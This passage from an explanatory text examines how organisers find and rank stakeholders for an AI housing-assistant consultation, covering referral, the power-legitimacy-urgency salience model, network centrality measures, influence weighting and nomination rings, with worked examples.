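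The main weakness of the test is that Lim collected the recommendations after the project had ended, when staff had already seen which departments the new cards affected and who had objected. People asked at the start of a project would not have had that experience. The list of 85 also came from the project's own records and from people who had been involved, so the referrals could have missed a group absent from both sources without lowering the measured recall.

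The setting also made referral easier than it would be in a city. Colleagues at a university can often identify each other by department and job title, but a lodger may be known only to their landlord. Even within organisations, people do not always reply to requests for names. Project teams that tried automating these requests with a web tool got valuable names on some projects but too few responses to be useful on others.

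### How AI projects find people

Few AI projects use a method as systematic as StakeNet. Kim and colleagues examined 37 projects that had involved members of the public or other stakeholders in developing AI, and recorded who had started the recruitment. Researchers started it in 24 projects, and participants started it in only five, for example by approaching researchers with a problem of their own. Four projects had no clear line between researchers and participants, and in six it was unclear who had recruited at least one of the groups. Some projects fall into more than one category.

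The projects also tended to recruit people who would use the system (24 projects) or who supplied or labelled data (23). People the system would make decisions about took part in 14. For the housing assistant, that would mean hearing more often from the landlord who asks for help with an eviction than from the lodger who has to leave.

The next table shows the channels that the projects used. Many used more than one.

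| Channel | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 22 | Charities, universities, employers, workers' groups |
| Media and platforms | 17 | Social media, radio, posters, websites for paid online tasks |
| Personal networks | 10 | Direct contacts, word of mouth, snowball sampling |
| Events | 6 | Conferences, workshops, village meetings |

The figure for personal networks is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues included unsolicited emails and door-to-door visits in this category, so fewer than ten projects may have relied on referral. But papers often leave out how the researchers met their participants, and the documentation for 20 of the 37 projects did not cover how at least one group was recruited, so the true number could just as easily be more than ten.

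The number may be higher, since all five AI researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues said they relied heavily on personal networks. However, the interviewers found these five through their own contacts, by approaching ten researchers they already knew of. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people recruited this way may be more inclined than most to work through contacts.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why researchers work this way. Most of the interviewees had trained as computer scientists, and one said their team had none of the expertise needed to approach a community directly. A partner organisation, such as a charity, already knows the people the researchers want to meet and may have staff who can arrange meetings. It may also have earned trust that the researchers lack. One interviewee said that what a university has done to a community in the past always affects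 its researchers' work there.

Approaching strangers takes a lot of effort and often fails. One interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local charities without starting a single collaboration. Researchers can reach more groups through the contacts they already have. Another interviewee had worked with an organisation that brought similar community groups together, and it introduced the researchers to many local groups. This is much like snowball sampling, except that organisations take the place of individuals and nobody records each round of referrals.

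Researchers in other areas of design also use their contacts to reach people with unusual experience. *Participatory design* (2024), a review of 88 articles, describes a project on new products for wheelchair athletes whose designers found four Paralympians through their network. Recruiting this way makes sense for learning what expert users need, but it would be a poor way to find out what most wheelchair users want, since few of them compete at that level.

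The interviewees knew that relying on contacts could narrow the range of views. One made a point of contacting strangers, warning that researchers who "stay too close to home" end up talking to people with the same interests. But time was limited, and another interviewee had left out a whole group of stakeholders because getting approval and making the arrangements could have added years to the study. That interviewee regretted the omission and thought that even a small, biased sample of the group would have been better than none.

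The city could also ask a partner organisation, such as the tenants' union, to recruit participants for the housing assistant. Members such as E would probably trust an invitation from B more than a letter from the housing office. But the union would mostly invite its own members, and G is not one of them. The city could hear from dozens of tenants without learning what lodgers want the assistant to do.

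## Ranking stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency

When referrals produce more names than organisers have time to interview, the organisers have to decide whom to interview first. The best-known method for setting this order comes from research on business management.

Following R. Edward Freeman's 1984 work, management researchers defined stakeholders broadly. Critics objected that nearly every living thing would qualify, so the definition did not help managers choose whose claims to deal with. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood offered a way to choose in their 1997 paper *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*. Salience is the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claim. In this model, it depends on whether managers think the stakeholder has power, legitimacy and urgency.

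### Three attributes and seven classes

In *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition*, Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit (2019) explain where the three attributes came from. Power is the ability to impose one's will on the organisation, and the model borrows three kinds of power from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Coercive power works through force, threats or lawsuits, utilitarian power through granting or withholding resources, and normative power through symbolic influence, such as public praise or disapproval from someone people respect.

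A stakeholder has legitimacy if people generally regard what the stakeholder does or asks for as proper by the standards of their society. Urgency consists of time sensitivity, which is how unacceptable the stakeholder finds a delay, and criticality, which is how much the claim matters to the stakeholder.

If each attribute is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations. Seven of them define a class of stakeholder.

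| Class | Attributes that managers perceive | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy, urgency | High |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate |
| Dormant | Power | Low |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low |

Under this model, someone without power, legitimacy or urgency is not a stakeholder. Its central claim is that a stakeholder's salience rises with the number of these attributes managers perceive.

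Dependent stakeholders are called that because they need someone else's power to get what they want. Mitchell, Agle and Wood gave the example of local residents after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, who had urgent and legitimate claims but had to rely on powerful allies or the company's goodwill.

People can also gain or lose attributes. Press coverage can suddenly make a claim urgent. Khurram and colleagues cite a case in which campaigners pushed Dutch financial institutions to use the power they already had to put pressure on IHC-Caland, a company with operations in Burma.

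### From describing attention to choosing participants

Mitchell, Agle and Wood built the model to describe whom managers attend to, not to recommend whom they should attend to. It predicts that a manager will give priority to a powerful investor with a pressing demand, whether or not the investor deserves it.

This distinction is easy to overlook. The paper's subtitle refers to "the Principle of Who and What Really Counts", which sounds like advice, and Khurram and colleagues call the model descriptive in one place and a tool for prioritising stakeholders in another.

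If the city uses salience to decide whom to consult, people who can already put pressure on it get another chance to influence it, and people without power rank lower because they lack it. That may be sensible for a company trying to avoid a lawsuit, but in a consultation meant to reflect the values of a whole population, it adds to an advantage some people already have.

The ranking may also reinforce itself. According to the review, a 2001 study of British water and electricity companies by Harvey and Schaefer found that stakeholders were less likely to make claims on the companies if managers did not see them as having the attributes. Managers who hear nothing from a group have little reason to change their opinion of it.

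The officials have a practical reason to pay attention to power. The housing assistant could fail if A, the housing officer, refused to let staff use it, so the officials should talk to A about how it will fit into the office's work. But A's ability to block the project does not make A's view on evictions more important than G's. The officials can negotiate with people whose cooperation they need and use other criteria to choose whose values to consult.

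### Classifying the seven people

The next table shows how the officials might classify everyone in the housing example. The entries apply only to the rule on eviction notices, and each includes an invented reason.

| Person | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, housing officer | Yes: can stop staff using the assistant | Yes: has a public duty to residents | No: can wait for the rule | Dominant |
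| B, tenants' union organiser | Yes: can organise protests | Yes: members elected B | Yes: members face eviction this month | Definitive |
| C, landlords' association secretary | Yes: members own flats the city needs | Yes: speaks for lawful businesses | No: members can already draft notices themselves | Dominant |
| D, legal-aid lawyer | Yes: can take the city to court | Yes: defends people's legal rights | No: no current case depends on the rule | Dominant |
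| E, tenant in the union | No: has little influence alone | Yes: could lose a home | No: has no dispute with the landlord | Discretionary |
| F, small landlord | No: has little influence alone | Yes: may lawfully seek to recover a property | No: is not trying to evict anyone | Discretionary |
| G, lodger without a contract | No: has no union, lawyer or written agreement | Yes: pays rent and could lose a home | Yes: may have to leave within days | Dependent |

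If each attribute is worth one point, B scores 3; A, C, D and G score 2; and E and F score 1. If the officials leave out power, B and G score 2 and everyone else scores 1.

This matters if the officials have time for only two interviews. If they score people on all three attributes, they would interview B and one of the four people tied for second place. G would have a 1 in 4 chance of being interviewed if they drew lots. If they left power out of the score, they would interview B and G.

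Several entries could reasonably be different. The officials might decide that E has power through the union. If F had a tenant who had stopped paying rent, F's claim would probably be urgent, and F would become a dependent stakeholder with the same score as G. The score counts attributes and, unlike the earlier weights by stake, doesn't measure how much someone stands to lose.

This assumes that the officials recognise G's claim. If they thought of a lodger without a contract as a guest with no right to stay, they would no longer see the claim as legitimate, and G would become a demanding stakeholder with 1 point. If they also did not know that G might have to leave within days, G would score 0 and no longer count as a stakeholder in the model, even though G's situation had not changed.

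The officials could still use the table as a warning about their own habits. If the model describes managers accurately, the officials are likely to overlook people who have a good claim but no power. They could look for the dependent and discretionary stakeholders on their list, here E, F and G, and check that each is heard. This would help only people already on the list.

### What studies of managers have found

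There is fairly good evidence that managers behave roughly as the model predicts. From more than 700 articles published between 1997 and 2017, Khurram and colleagues selected 57 that clearly used or developed the model. Thirteen of these examined it at a single point in time, and their findings broadly support it. One of the first, a 1999 survey of chief executives by Agle, Mitchell and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, found a strong relationship between the attributes and salience.

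This evidence calls for some caution because researchers who apply a model may be more sympathetic to it than those who ignore it. In surveys, the same manager may also rate both a person's power and the priority that person gets, so a general impression that the person matters could raise both ratings.

There is less evidence about change over time. In their review, Khurram and colleagues list 14 studies that looked at change, but they found only one that tested whether the relationship between the attributes and salience holds over time. That study, which two of them had carried out, supported the model, though they describe it as a series of snapshots taken under restricted conditions.

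Highly salient stakeholders can also receive different kinds of treatment. In a 2007 survey that the review describes, Mattingly found that companies cooperated more with stakeholders who had power and legitimacy, while they communicated with those who had urgency. A dependent stakeholder like G might therefore get a prompt reply but have no part in writing the rule.

The most useful study for the city is *A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers* (Parent and Deephouse, 2007). It compared the organising committees of two large sporting events, the Pan American Games and the Games of La Francophonie (a competition for French-speaking countries). Parent and Deephouse interviewed managers at three levels of each committee and found, as the earlier studies had, that managers perceived stakeholders as more salient when they had more of the three attributes of power,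 legitimacy and urgency.

They also found that a manager's rank and role affected which stakeholders the manager identified and how salient those stakeholders seemed. Rank and role also changed how strongly the attributes were related to salience (a moderating effect). Two managers on the same committee could therefore rank stakeholders differently even if they agreed about who had power.

The head of the city's housing department might spend the week meeting A, C and D, while a clerk at the front desk talks to people who have just lost a room. The officials could ask both to fill in the classification table separately and then compare their answers. If the two disagreed about G, the officials would learn that someone on the staff knows about lodgers.

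Most of the stakeholders in the study were definitive, dominant or dormant, all of which are classes with power. Stakeholders in the three classes without power (dependent, discretionary and demanding) were rare. Perhaps few powerless groups had a claim on a sporting event, or perhaps the managers overlooked those that did. Interviews with managers cannot easily settle this, because managers would not mention a claim they had not noticed.

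Parent and Deephouse found that power had the greatest effect on salience, followed by urgency and then legitimacy. Utilitarian power mattered most, which is plausible for events that depend on other people's money and venues. If the city's officials also gave most weight to power, they would rank A, C and D ahead of G rather than leave the four-way tie for second place to chance.

Other studies differ on the order. The 1999 survey of chief executives found that urgency was one of the best predictors of salience. Khurram and colleagues suspect that the order depends on the organisation. A charity may give more weight to legitimacy, and a company to control of resources. A city is neither a charity nor a company, so findings about sports committees and chief executives are only a rough guide to what its officials will do.

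Their review also criticises the field for neglecting managers' mistakes. Managers can overestimate or underestimate a stakeholder's attributes, and the review takes two possible reasons from psychology. People tend to see things they put in the same category as more alike than they are, so officials who file lodgers under "tenants" may assume that E can speak for G. People also tend to see what they expect, especially in complicated situations. An official who expects trouble from landlords may read C's polite letter as a threat and overestimate C's power.

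Tashman and Raelin proposed in 2013 that managers' opinions alone should not determine a stakeholder's salience to an organisation. They argued that salience also depends on how the stakeholder and other stakeholders see the claim, what institutions expect, and moral norms that apply across societies. This would let G dispute the officials' view that a lodger is only a guest, if somebody asked G or G knew about the consultation.

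### Revising the model

Researchers have suggested four further attributes: proximity, frequency of contact, status and organisation. Adding these may well improve predictions of whom managers notice, but it would make the model worse for choosing participants. For example, a score for frequent contact would favour people whom officials already meet. Ali, who proposed organisation as an attribute in 2017, pointed out that managers may ignore groups with legitimate claims because the groups have no collective voice. This explains well why lodgers get overlooked, but lacking a collective voice is a poor reason to rank them lower.

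Some researchers also count a central position in a network as a form of power, because a well-placed person can give or refuse access to others. Organisers can use the referrals to calculate how central each person is, as the next section explains.

The revision by Neville, Bell and Whitwell (2011) looks more promising because it makes moral legitimacy central. Khurram and colleagues report three main changes. Urgency no longer helps identify who is a stakeholder, only moral legitimacy counts as legitimacy, and each attribute is a matter of degree rather than simply present or absent.

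The argument about legitimacy starts from three types that Mark Suchman distinguished in 1995. Someone has pragmatic legitimacy when an organisation accepts them because they offer it something useful. Cognitive legitimacy is greater the less thought people need before they accept someone, and greatest when they take the person for granted. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement about whether something is right.

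Neville, Bell and Whitwell argued that pragmatic legitimacy is hard to distinguish from power over resources. If C's association owns flats that the city needs, a manager could count those flats towards both C's power and C's legitimacy. Restricting legitimacy to moral legitimacy prevents this double counting. Neville, Bell and Whitwell also excluded cognitive legitimacy because it does not depend on how people evaluate a claim.

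Khurram and colleagues agree only in part. For Suchman, pragmatic legitimacy also includes a reputation for honesty, decency and wisdom, which is different from having resources. Khurram and colleagues worry that removing pragmatic legitimacy entirely would also remove some of the model's moral content.

It also helps to separate a claim from whoever makes it, as Eesley and Lenox proposed in 2006. When Greenpeace calls for action on global warming, for example, we can judge the call separately from Greenpeace. So the city need not count the lack of a contract against G's claim. Officials can decide whether someone who pays rent should get fair warning before losing a room, even if they haven't decided whether G is a respectable witness.

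The dispute about urgency affects G more directly. Neville, Bell and Whitwell thought that power and legitimacy determine who is a stakeholder, and that urgency alone is not enough. If either power or legitimacy is sufficient, G still qualifies through legitimacy. Not requiring urgency helps people who keep quiet, because some researchers measure urgency by how persistently and assertively someone presses a claim. G might be desperate and still say nothing for fear of angering the landlord.

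If an organiser also removed urgency from the ranking, G would fall from joint second to joint last. Only power and legitimacy would count, so A, B, C and D would have 2 points each, and E, F and G would have 1.

The revision treats the attributes as matters of degree, but it still includes power. Suppose the officials rate power and moral legitimacy from 0 to 3 and add the two numbers. The revision does not prescribe this formula, but it is a natural way to use degrees. G gets 0 for power and 3 for legitimacy. A large property company that wants help keeping deposits illegally gets 3 for power and 0 for legitimacy. The two tie, although the company's claim deserves no weight.

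The revision fixes the double counting and gives a clearer account of legitimacy, but it does not answer the objection about power. To answer it, the officials would have to leave power out of the score when they decide whose values to consult. They would then need reasons for calling one claim more legitimate than another, which they could draw from the principles for deciding who has a claim to be asked. The officials would still make the judgement, so G would remain at risk if they thought of lodgers as guests.

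### How UK policy documents use the word "stakeholder"

The way public bodies describe a consultation can also give some groups more prominence. In *Who's at stake?*, Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues (2025) examined 194 documents on technology policy that UK public bodies published from 2017 to early 2023. They found the word "stakeholder" in 141 of them and categorised how each document used it. Many documents used the word in several ways, so the categories overlap.

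| Use of the word | Share of the 141 documents |
|---|---|
| "Stakeholders" with no description | 81% |
| "Other" or "some" stakeholders | 47% |
| A specific group, such as industry stakeholders | 46% |
| "Key" or "relevant" stakeholders | 41% |
| "Diverse" stakeholders or "a range of" them | 39% |

Documents about business named specific stakeholders most often. Named groups and "key" stakeholders often appeared in accounts of past discussions, while phrases such as "a range of stakeholders" appeared mostly in future plans. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the word "stakeholder" tends to confirm the influence of groups that already have it, while everyone else gets a vague promise of inclusion.

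They also counted the sources cited across all 194 documents. Just over half of the citations were to other UK government publications. Industry accounted for 15%, academia for 13% and civil society, including charities and campaign groups, for 7%. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, since a company or charity may change an official's mind in a meeting that no document mentions. A department also has good reason to cite an existing strategy that it is carrying out. But when a document refers only to "stakeholders", readers have little other evidence of whose views shaped the policy.

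Reports by the Children's Commissioner were an exception. They did not use the word "stakeholder" but named groups such as children and parents, and they were among the reports that relied most on civil society sources. Taylor and colleagues recommend that policy-makers stop using the term and name the people they mean.

The city could easily do the same. Its officials might interview A, B, C and D, the four people with power in the classification table, and report that they had consulted "key housing stakeholders" and would engage with "wider stakeholders" later. Readers could not tell from this whether a lodger had taken part. If the officials listed the groups by name, they would have to write that they had consulted no lodgers without a contract.

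## Ranking stakeholders by their position in a network

The salience scores depended on what the officials thought of each person. Organisers can instead use the recommendations they have already collected to rank people by what participants think of one another. Lim and colleagues did this for the access-card project, using StakeNet to rank people by several measures of centrality. A person's centrality is a number that measures how prominent their position in the network is.

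Researchers disagree about what makes a position central. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, started from an undisputed case, a star-shaped network where one person is linked to everyone and the others have no links among themselves. The person in the middle has the most links, is nearest to everyone, and lies on the shortest route between every other pair. In most real networks, different people can come first on each of these measures, so the choice among them affects the ranking.

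### Five measures of centrality

**In-degree** is the number of people who recommend someone. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if person i recommends person j, and 0 otherwise. Then

in-degree of j = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ.

A, D and E recommend B, so B's in-degree is 3. People rank higher on this measure when more people recommend them, and every recommendation counts the same.

**Closeness** depends on the number of steps between people. If d(i, j) is the length of the shortest chain of recommendations from i to j, then

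closeness of j = 1 / Σᵢ d(i, j).

It takes one step to get to B from A, D or E, two from C and three from F. The five distances add up to 8, so B's closeness is 1/8. This version gives high scores to people who are easy to find. If we instead measure the steps from j to everyone else, high scores go to people who are good starting points for a search, and A scores highest, with a total of 7 steps to the other five people.

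**Betweenness** counts how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two others. Let gᵢₖ be the number of shortest chains from i to k, and gᵢₖ(j) the number of those that pass through j. Then

betweenness of j = Σ gᵢₖ(j) / gᵢₖ,

adding up over every pair i and k that does not include j. Freeman's formula was for links that run both ways, and White and Borgatti (1994), in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*, extended it to links with a direction. The shortest chain from E to F, for example, runs through B, D, A and C, so each of those four gets one point. A gets 12 points in all, out of a possible 20. Betweenness rewards go-betweens, who may be able to help people communicate or stop them from doing so. Freeman noted the earlier idea that someone in this position can influence a group by withholding or distorting information.

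**Eigenvector centrality** gives more credit for a recommendation from someone who also scores highly:

xⱼ = (1/λ) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ.

Here x is a person's score and λ is a constant that makes all the equations consistent. Each score depends on other people's scores, but in this network a computer can solve the equations by repetition. It starts by giving everyone the same score. It then replaces each person's score with the sum of their recommenders' scores, rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats these two steps until the scores stop changing.

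**PageRank**, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin devised for ranking web pages, also takes account of how many people each participant recommends. If kᵢ is the number of people whom i recommends and n is the number of people in the network, then

PRⱼ = (1 − d)/n + d Σᵢ aᵢⱼ PRᵢ/kᵢ.

The damping factor, d, is usually 0.85. With six people, everyone starts with 0.15/6 = 0.025. B also receives a third of A's score, half of D's and all of E's, after multiplying by 0.85:

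0.025 + 0.85 × (0.167/3 + 0.188/2 + 0.140) = 0.271.

A recommendation therefore counts more when it comes from someone who makes few. The tenant, E, adds more to B's score than the housing officer, A, because A's score is split three ways.

The next table gives the results for the six people with recorded recommendations. It uses the version of closeness that measures how easy a person is to find.

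| Person | In-degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, housing officer | 2 | 0.111 | 12 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| B, tenants' union organiser | 3 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.275 | 0.271 |
| C, landlords' association secretary | 2 | 0.091 | 8 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| D, legal-aid lawyer | 2 | 0.111 | 6 | 0.229 | 0.188 |
| E, tenant in the union | 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.140 |
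| F, small landlord | 1 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.087 |

B leads on every measure except betweenness, where A comes first. If the officials had time for two interviews and chose by PageRank, they would interview B and D and hear from nobody on the landlords' side. If they chose by betweenness, they would interview A and either B or C, since those two tie for second. C has two recommendations and E has only one, but E has the higher eigenvector score because E's recommendation comes from B, the highest scorer.

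G has no score because G is not in the network. Adding G would not help much, since nobody recommends G, so G's in-degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality would all be zero. G's PageRank would be about 0.02 under the usual treatment of people who recommend nobody, far below F's score.

### How well the rankings matched the access-card project

Lim's reconstruction of the access-card project included a ranking of the roles by priority, so rankings like these can be compared with the organisation's own priorities. Derek Jones reanalysed her data in *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* and checked how closely several centrality measures reproduced the priority ranking. He used both the open nominations Lim had collected by referral and the answers to her closed list of possible stakeholders.

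Jones calculated a score for each person and sorted everyone from highest to lowest. He then ranked each role by its highest-placed member, so one prominent person could raise a whole role. He measured the correlation between this order and the reconstructed one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Open nominations | Closed list |
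|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Out-degree (how many people someone names) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Closeness | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Betweenness | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Eigenvector | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| PageRank | 0.60 | 0.71 |

All the correlations were positive, so the recommendations contained information about the project's priorities. But the results don't identify a best measure. Betweenness had the highest correlation on the open nominations and the lowest on the closed list. The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.2 on either side of each figure, which is wider than most of the differences in the table. Jones also gave extra weight to the top of the ranking, which made little difference.

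Two rankings can have a correlation of 0.71 and still disagree about who belongs near the top. Suppose the city's own order of priority is A, B, C, D, E, F, and PageRank's is B, D, A, C, E, F. These orders have that correlation, but the lawyer (D) moves from fourth place to second and the housing officer (A) drops from first to third. If the city could interview only two people, using PageRank would replace the housing officer with the lawyer.

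### Why a good match does not make a ranking fair

Lim reconstructed what she called the "ground truth" from the project's own records and people, so it may not show how much each role deserved to count. If the project gave too much priority to managers and too little to students, a centrality measure with the same bias would correlate better with this ground truth.

The two rankings were not fully independent either. Jones acknowledged that hindsight had probably affected the recommendations, so some of the agreement may exist only because staff remembered the project's priorities.

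Before comparing the two lists, Jones also had to remove any role that did not appear in both. That was a reasonable way to handle the missing data, but it means that leaving out a role did not lower a ranking's score in this test. In the housing example, the city's order and the network's order could have a correlation of 1 even if G appeared in neither.

Jones noted that nothing showed a different ranking would have made the project just as successful. But the university ran the project only once, with one set of priorities, so the comparison cannot show whether another ranking would have done better or worse. *Using Genetic Algorithms to Search for Key Stakeholders in Large-Scale Software Projects* (Lim, Harman and Susi, 2013) compared what each stakeholder had asked for with what a large software project had built, and used a computer search to find the stakeholders whose requests best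 explained the result. The search identified key stakeholders accurately, but it also found many different good solutions. If several sets of people can explain the same outcome, it is hard to treat any one ranking as the correct one.

Whether a ranking is good also depends on its purpose. Jones thought that people in roles that paid a large share of a project's costs would presumably want higher priority, and he noted that his analysis left this out. A university buying a card system may want to consider who is paying, but a city asking what an AI system should say about evictions has no good reason to give someone's values more weight because they contribute more money.

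### Turning ranks into weights

Some methods use centrality to decide how much each person's answers count, as well as whom to interview. In *StakeRare*, Lim and Finkelstein (2012) asked stakeholders to rate possible requirements (things the software should do) and weighted the ratings by each person's influence in the network. The method also suggested other requirements that a person might care about. They tested it with data from 87 stakeholders and reported that it produced a more complete and more accurately prioritised list than the project's existing method, in a fraction of the time.

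Asif, Masud and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, set out the formulas. Organisers first rank the roles. If R is the number of the lowest rank, a role's influence is

(R + 1 − the role's rank) / the sum of (R + 1 − rank) over all roles.

With three roles, the numerators are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. The first role therefore gets 3/6 of the influence, the second 2/6 and the third 1/6. Organisers apply the same formula to the people within each role, and then multiply the two results:

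project influence = influence of the role × influence within the role.

The importance of a requirement is the sum of everyone's ratings, with each rating multiplied by that person's project influence.

In the housing example, the officials could divide the six people into three roles: tenants and their advocates (B, D and E), the city (A), and landlords (C and F). They could then rank each role by its highest PageRank score, as Jones did. The tenants' side would come first because B has the highest score of the six, followed by the city and then the landlords.

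| Person | Influence of role | Influence within role | Project influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, housing officer | 2/6 | 1 | 12/36 |
| B, tenants' union organiser | 3/6 | 3/6 | 9/36 |
| C, landlords' association secretary | 1/6 | 2/3 | 4/36 |
| D, legal-aid lawyer | 3/6 | 2/6 | 6/36 |
| E, tenant in the union | 3/6 | 1/6 | 3/36 |
| F, small landlord | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/36 |

A has a much lower PageRank than B but more influence, because A is the only person in the city's role and does not share that role's influence. Suppose everyone gives a 5 to whichever eviction rule leaves them better off, and a 0 to the other. A, C, D and F are better off if the assistant drafts the notice, so drafting scores 24/36 × 5, or about 3.3, and referral to an adviser scores about 1.7. The sum does not include a rating from G, who would lose a room under the winning rule.

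Each person's share of the influence also depends on how the officials define the roles. If they put the lawyer in a separate role, the four roles would have 4/10, 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10 of the influence. A's share would fall from 33% to 20% and D's would rise from 17% to 30%, even though nobody had changed a recommendation.

Oddly, the formula also makes the ratio of the top role's influence to the bottom role's always equal the number of roles, provided there are no ties. With ten roles, the top one has ten times as much influence as the bottom one. The formula ignores the size of the gaps between people's scores, so a narrow lead counts the same as a wide one. Jones thought the centrality scores themselves might measure differences in priority better than ranks do, though he said only experience would show this. Using the scores would remove the problem with ranks, but organisers would still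 need a reason to treat centrality as a measure of how much someone's opinion should count.

Asif and colleagues extended the method by predicting some of the ratings for new requirements instead of collecting them all. On the access-card data, this reduced contact with stakeholders by between 13.5% and 27%, while the correlation with the reconstructed priorities stayed similar. This reduction would be useful for choosing software features, but in a consultation about values, predicting ratings could attribute to a heavily weighted participant a view that they never expressed.

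### Nomination rings

Once recommendations affect people's influence, participants have a reason to recommend their friends. Suppose the city lets anyone join the consultation online. Three newcomers sign up and each names F, the small landlord, but nobody names them. F's in-degree rises from 1 to 4, above everyone else's, although F's stake in the rules has not changed.

F could go further by naming the newcomers in return, which would create a nomination ring, a group of people who agree to recommend one another. The next table shows F's score on four measures, with F's rank among the original six people in brackets.

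| Measure | Before | Three newcomers name F | F also names them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 1 (joint last) | 4 (first) | 4 (first) |
| Betweenness | 0 (joint last) | 15 (third) | 36 (first) |
| Eigenvector | 0.061 (last) | 0.061 (last) | 0.176 (first) |
| PageRank | 0.087 (last) | 0.133 (fifth) | 0.216 (first) |

The first attempt doesn't raise F's score under eigenvector centrality, because nobody recommends the newcomers, so their scores are zero and they have nothing to pass on to F. PageRank gives the newcomers a small score just for being in the network, so F gains a little. C rises from fourth place to second, because F recommends only C and passes the extra score along. The full ring raises F's score under both measures. Once F recommends the newcomers, their scores rise, and they pass most of the increase back to F.

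Limiting how many names each person can give would not prevent this, since each newcomer names only one. The officials could check that newcomers have a real connection to housing in the city, or count only one recommendation per household. But honest recommendations can produce the same pattern as those from F's friends, for example if three lodgers joined late and all named a neighbour who had helped them. The officials could not tell the two cases apart from the links alone and would have to talk to the people involved.

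### Reducing in-group bias

People can unintentionally distort a ranking through in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. B recommends a lawyer and a tenant, while F recommends only the secretary of the landlords' association. Both may sincerely believe they have named the people who matter most. If one side has more people in the network, or its members are more willing to answer, that side will collect more recommendations.

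*A Social Network Based Process to Minimize In-Group Biasedness During Requirement Engineering* (Mughal, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) describes a process meant to reduce in-group bias by combining a hybrid centrality measure with ratings of stakeholders' power, legitimacy and urgency. In a controlled experiment, one group used the process on a sample set of stakeholders and another group worked without it. The first group was better at identifying the stakeholders and their requirements, ranked the stakeholders significantly better, and showed less bias.

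This result is encouraging, but the comparison group had no social-network process, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding the salience ratings from the effect of having a systematic procedure. A group that used centrality alone would have made the comparison more informative.

Combining the two measures could plausibly help because participants supply the recommendations and organisers supply the salience ratings, so a favourite of one group will not necessarily do well with the other. As a simple illustration, suppose we multiply a person's in-degree by the number of salience attributes they have. After the three newcomers name F, F scores 4 × 1 = 4 and B scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the recommendations from F's friends no longer put F first.

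The same calculation gives G a score of 0 × 2 = 0. Adding the numbers instead would give G 2 points, the same as E, but only if the officials already knew about G. Combining the numbers is also open to the objection to counting power. Officials and participants may both tend to look to the same prominent people, and combining their opinions would then strengthen the bias.

### Centrality as a guide to reaching people

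Centrality is most useful for planning how to find and contact people. A has the highest betweenness because only A connects the tenants' side of the housing network (B, D and E) to the landlords' side (C and F). If the officials started with E and A did not reply, they would never hear of C or F, which is another reason to choose a seed from each side.

The direction of the links matters because a high in-degree shows only that many people suggest someone, and the officials also need people who can suggest others. Following A's recommendations reaches everyone else in the network within two steps, while following E's takes five. The officials should therefore ask A for names early, even if they give A's opinions about evictions no extra weight.

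Linåker, Regnell and Damian (2022) also put centrality to practical use in *A Method for Analyzing Stakeholders' Influence*. Their method is for companies that rely on open-source software, which many organisations and volunteers develop together. A company records who takes part in the same discussions, gives more weight to those who contribute more, and combines four centrality measures into an influence score. It can then look for possible partners and competitors, and find out what they want from the software. They demonstrated the method on Apache Hadoop, a large open-source project.

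A company in that position needs to know who has influence, whether or not they deserve it. Contributors gain influence by being active, so the score reflects how much time they can spend on the project. It also depends on how the company groups them. The method generally treats all of a firm's employees as one stakeholder, and it allows separate hobbyists to be combined into one. These choices may be sensible for predicting what the project will do next, but hobbyists grouped together because they have no employer in the project may hold different values.

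Someone's job can also put them in a central position. *ERP projects Internal Stakeholder network and how it influences the projects outcome* (2013) mapped the working relationships in three projects to introduce business software. In one, the project manager had 10 of the 12 possible relationships. That makes the manager a good person to ask for introductions, but it doesn't show that the software matters more to the manager than to the staff who will use it every day.

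Centrality has limits even as a guide to communication. Early experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked centrality to how efficiently groups solved problems and whom their members saw as leaders, but many later experiments produced confusing or contradictory results. Freeman still thought that centrality affected how groups organised themselves for at least some problems. The officials should treat a high score as a reason to contact someone, then check whether that person leads them to others.

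### Centrality as a measure of whose values count

The case for giving central people more weight is that recommendations contain knowledge that organisers lack. A city official may know less than tenants and lawyers do about who understands evictions. PageRank and eigenvector centrality also allow for some people being better judges than others. If officials want to know which legal problems lodgers usually face, it makes sense to pay particular attention to someone whom several well-informed people recommend.

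But asking whom the city should consult is different from asking whose values should count for more. E may have recommended B because B is easy to contact or knows a lot about housing law. The StakeRare formula gives B's preferences three times the weight of E's own, and E has not agreed to that. If the officials had asked "Who should speak for you?", E's answer would give B some authority to represent E, but none to represent F or G.

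A link also records very little about the relationship behind it. *REConnect* (2025), which proposes a more participatory way of deciding what software should do, puts trust between developers and stakeholders at the centre of the work, along with an understanding of people's lived experience. If a housing officer recommends a union organiser, the link shows that the officer thinks the city should talk to the organiser, but not whether tenants trust the organiser or whether the organiser understands what it is like to rent a room without a contract.

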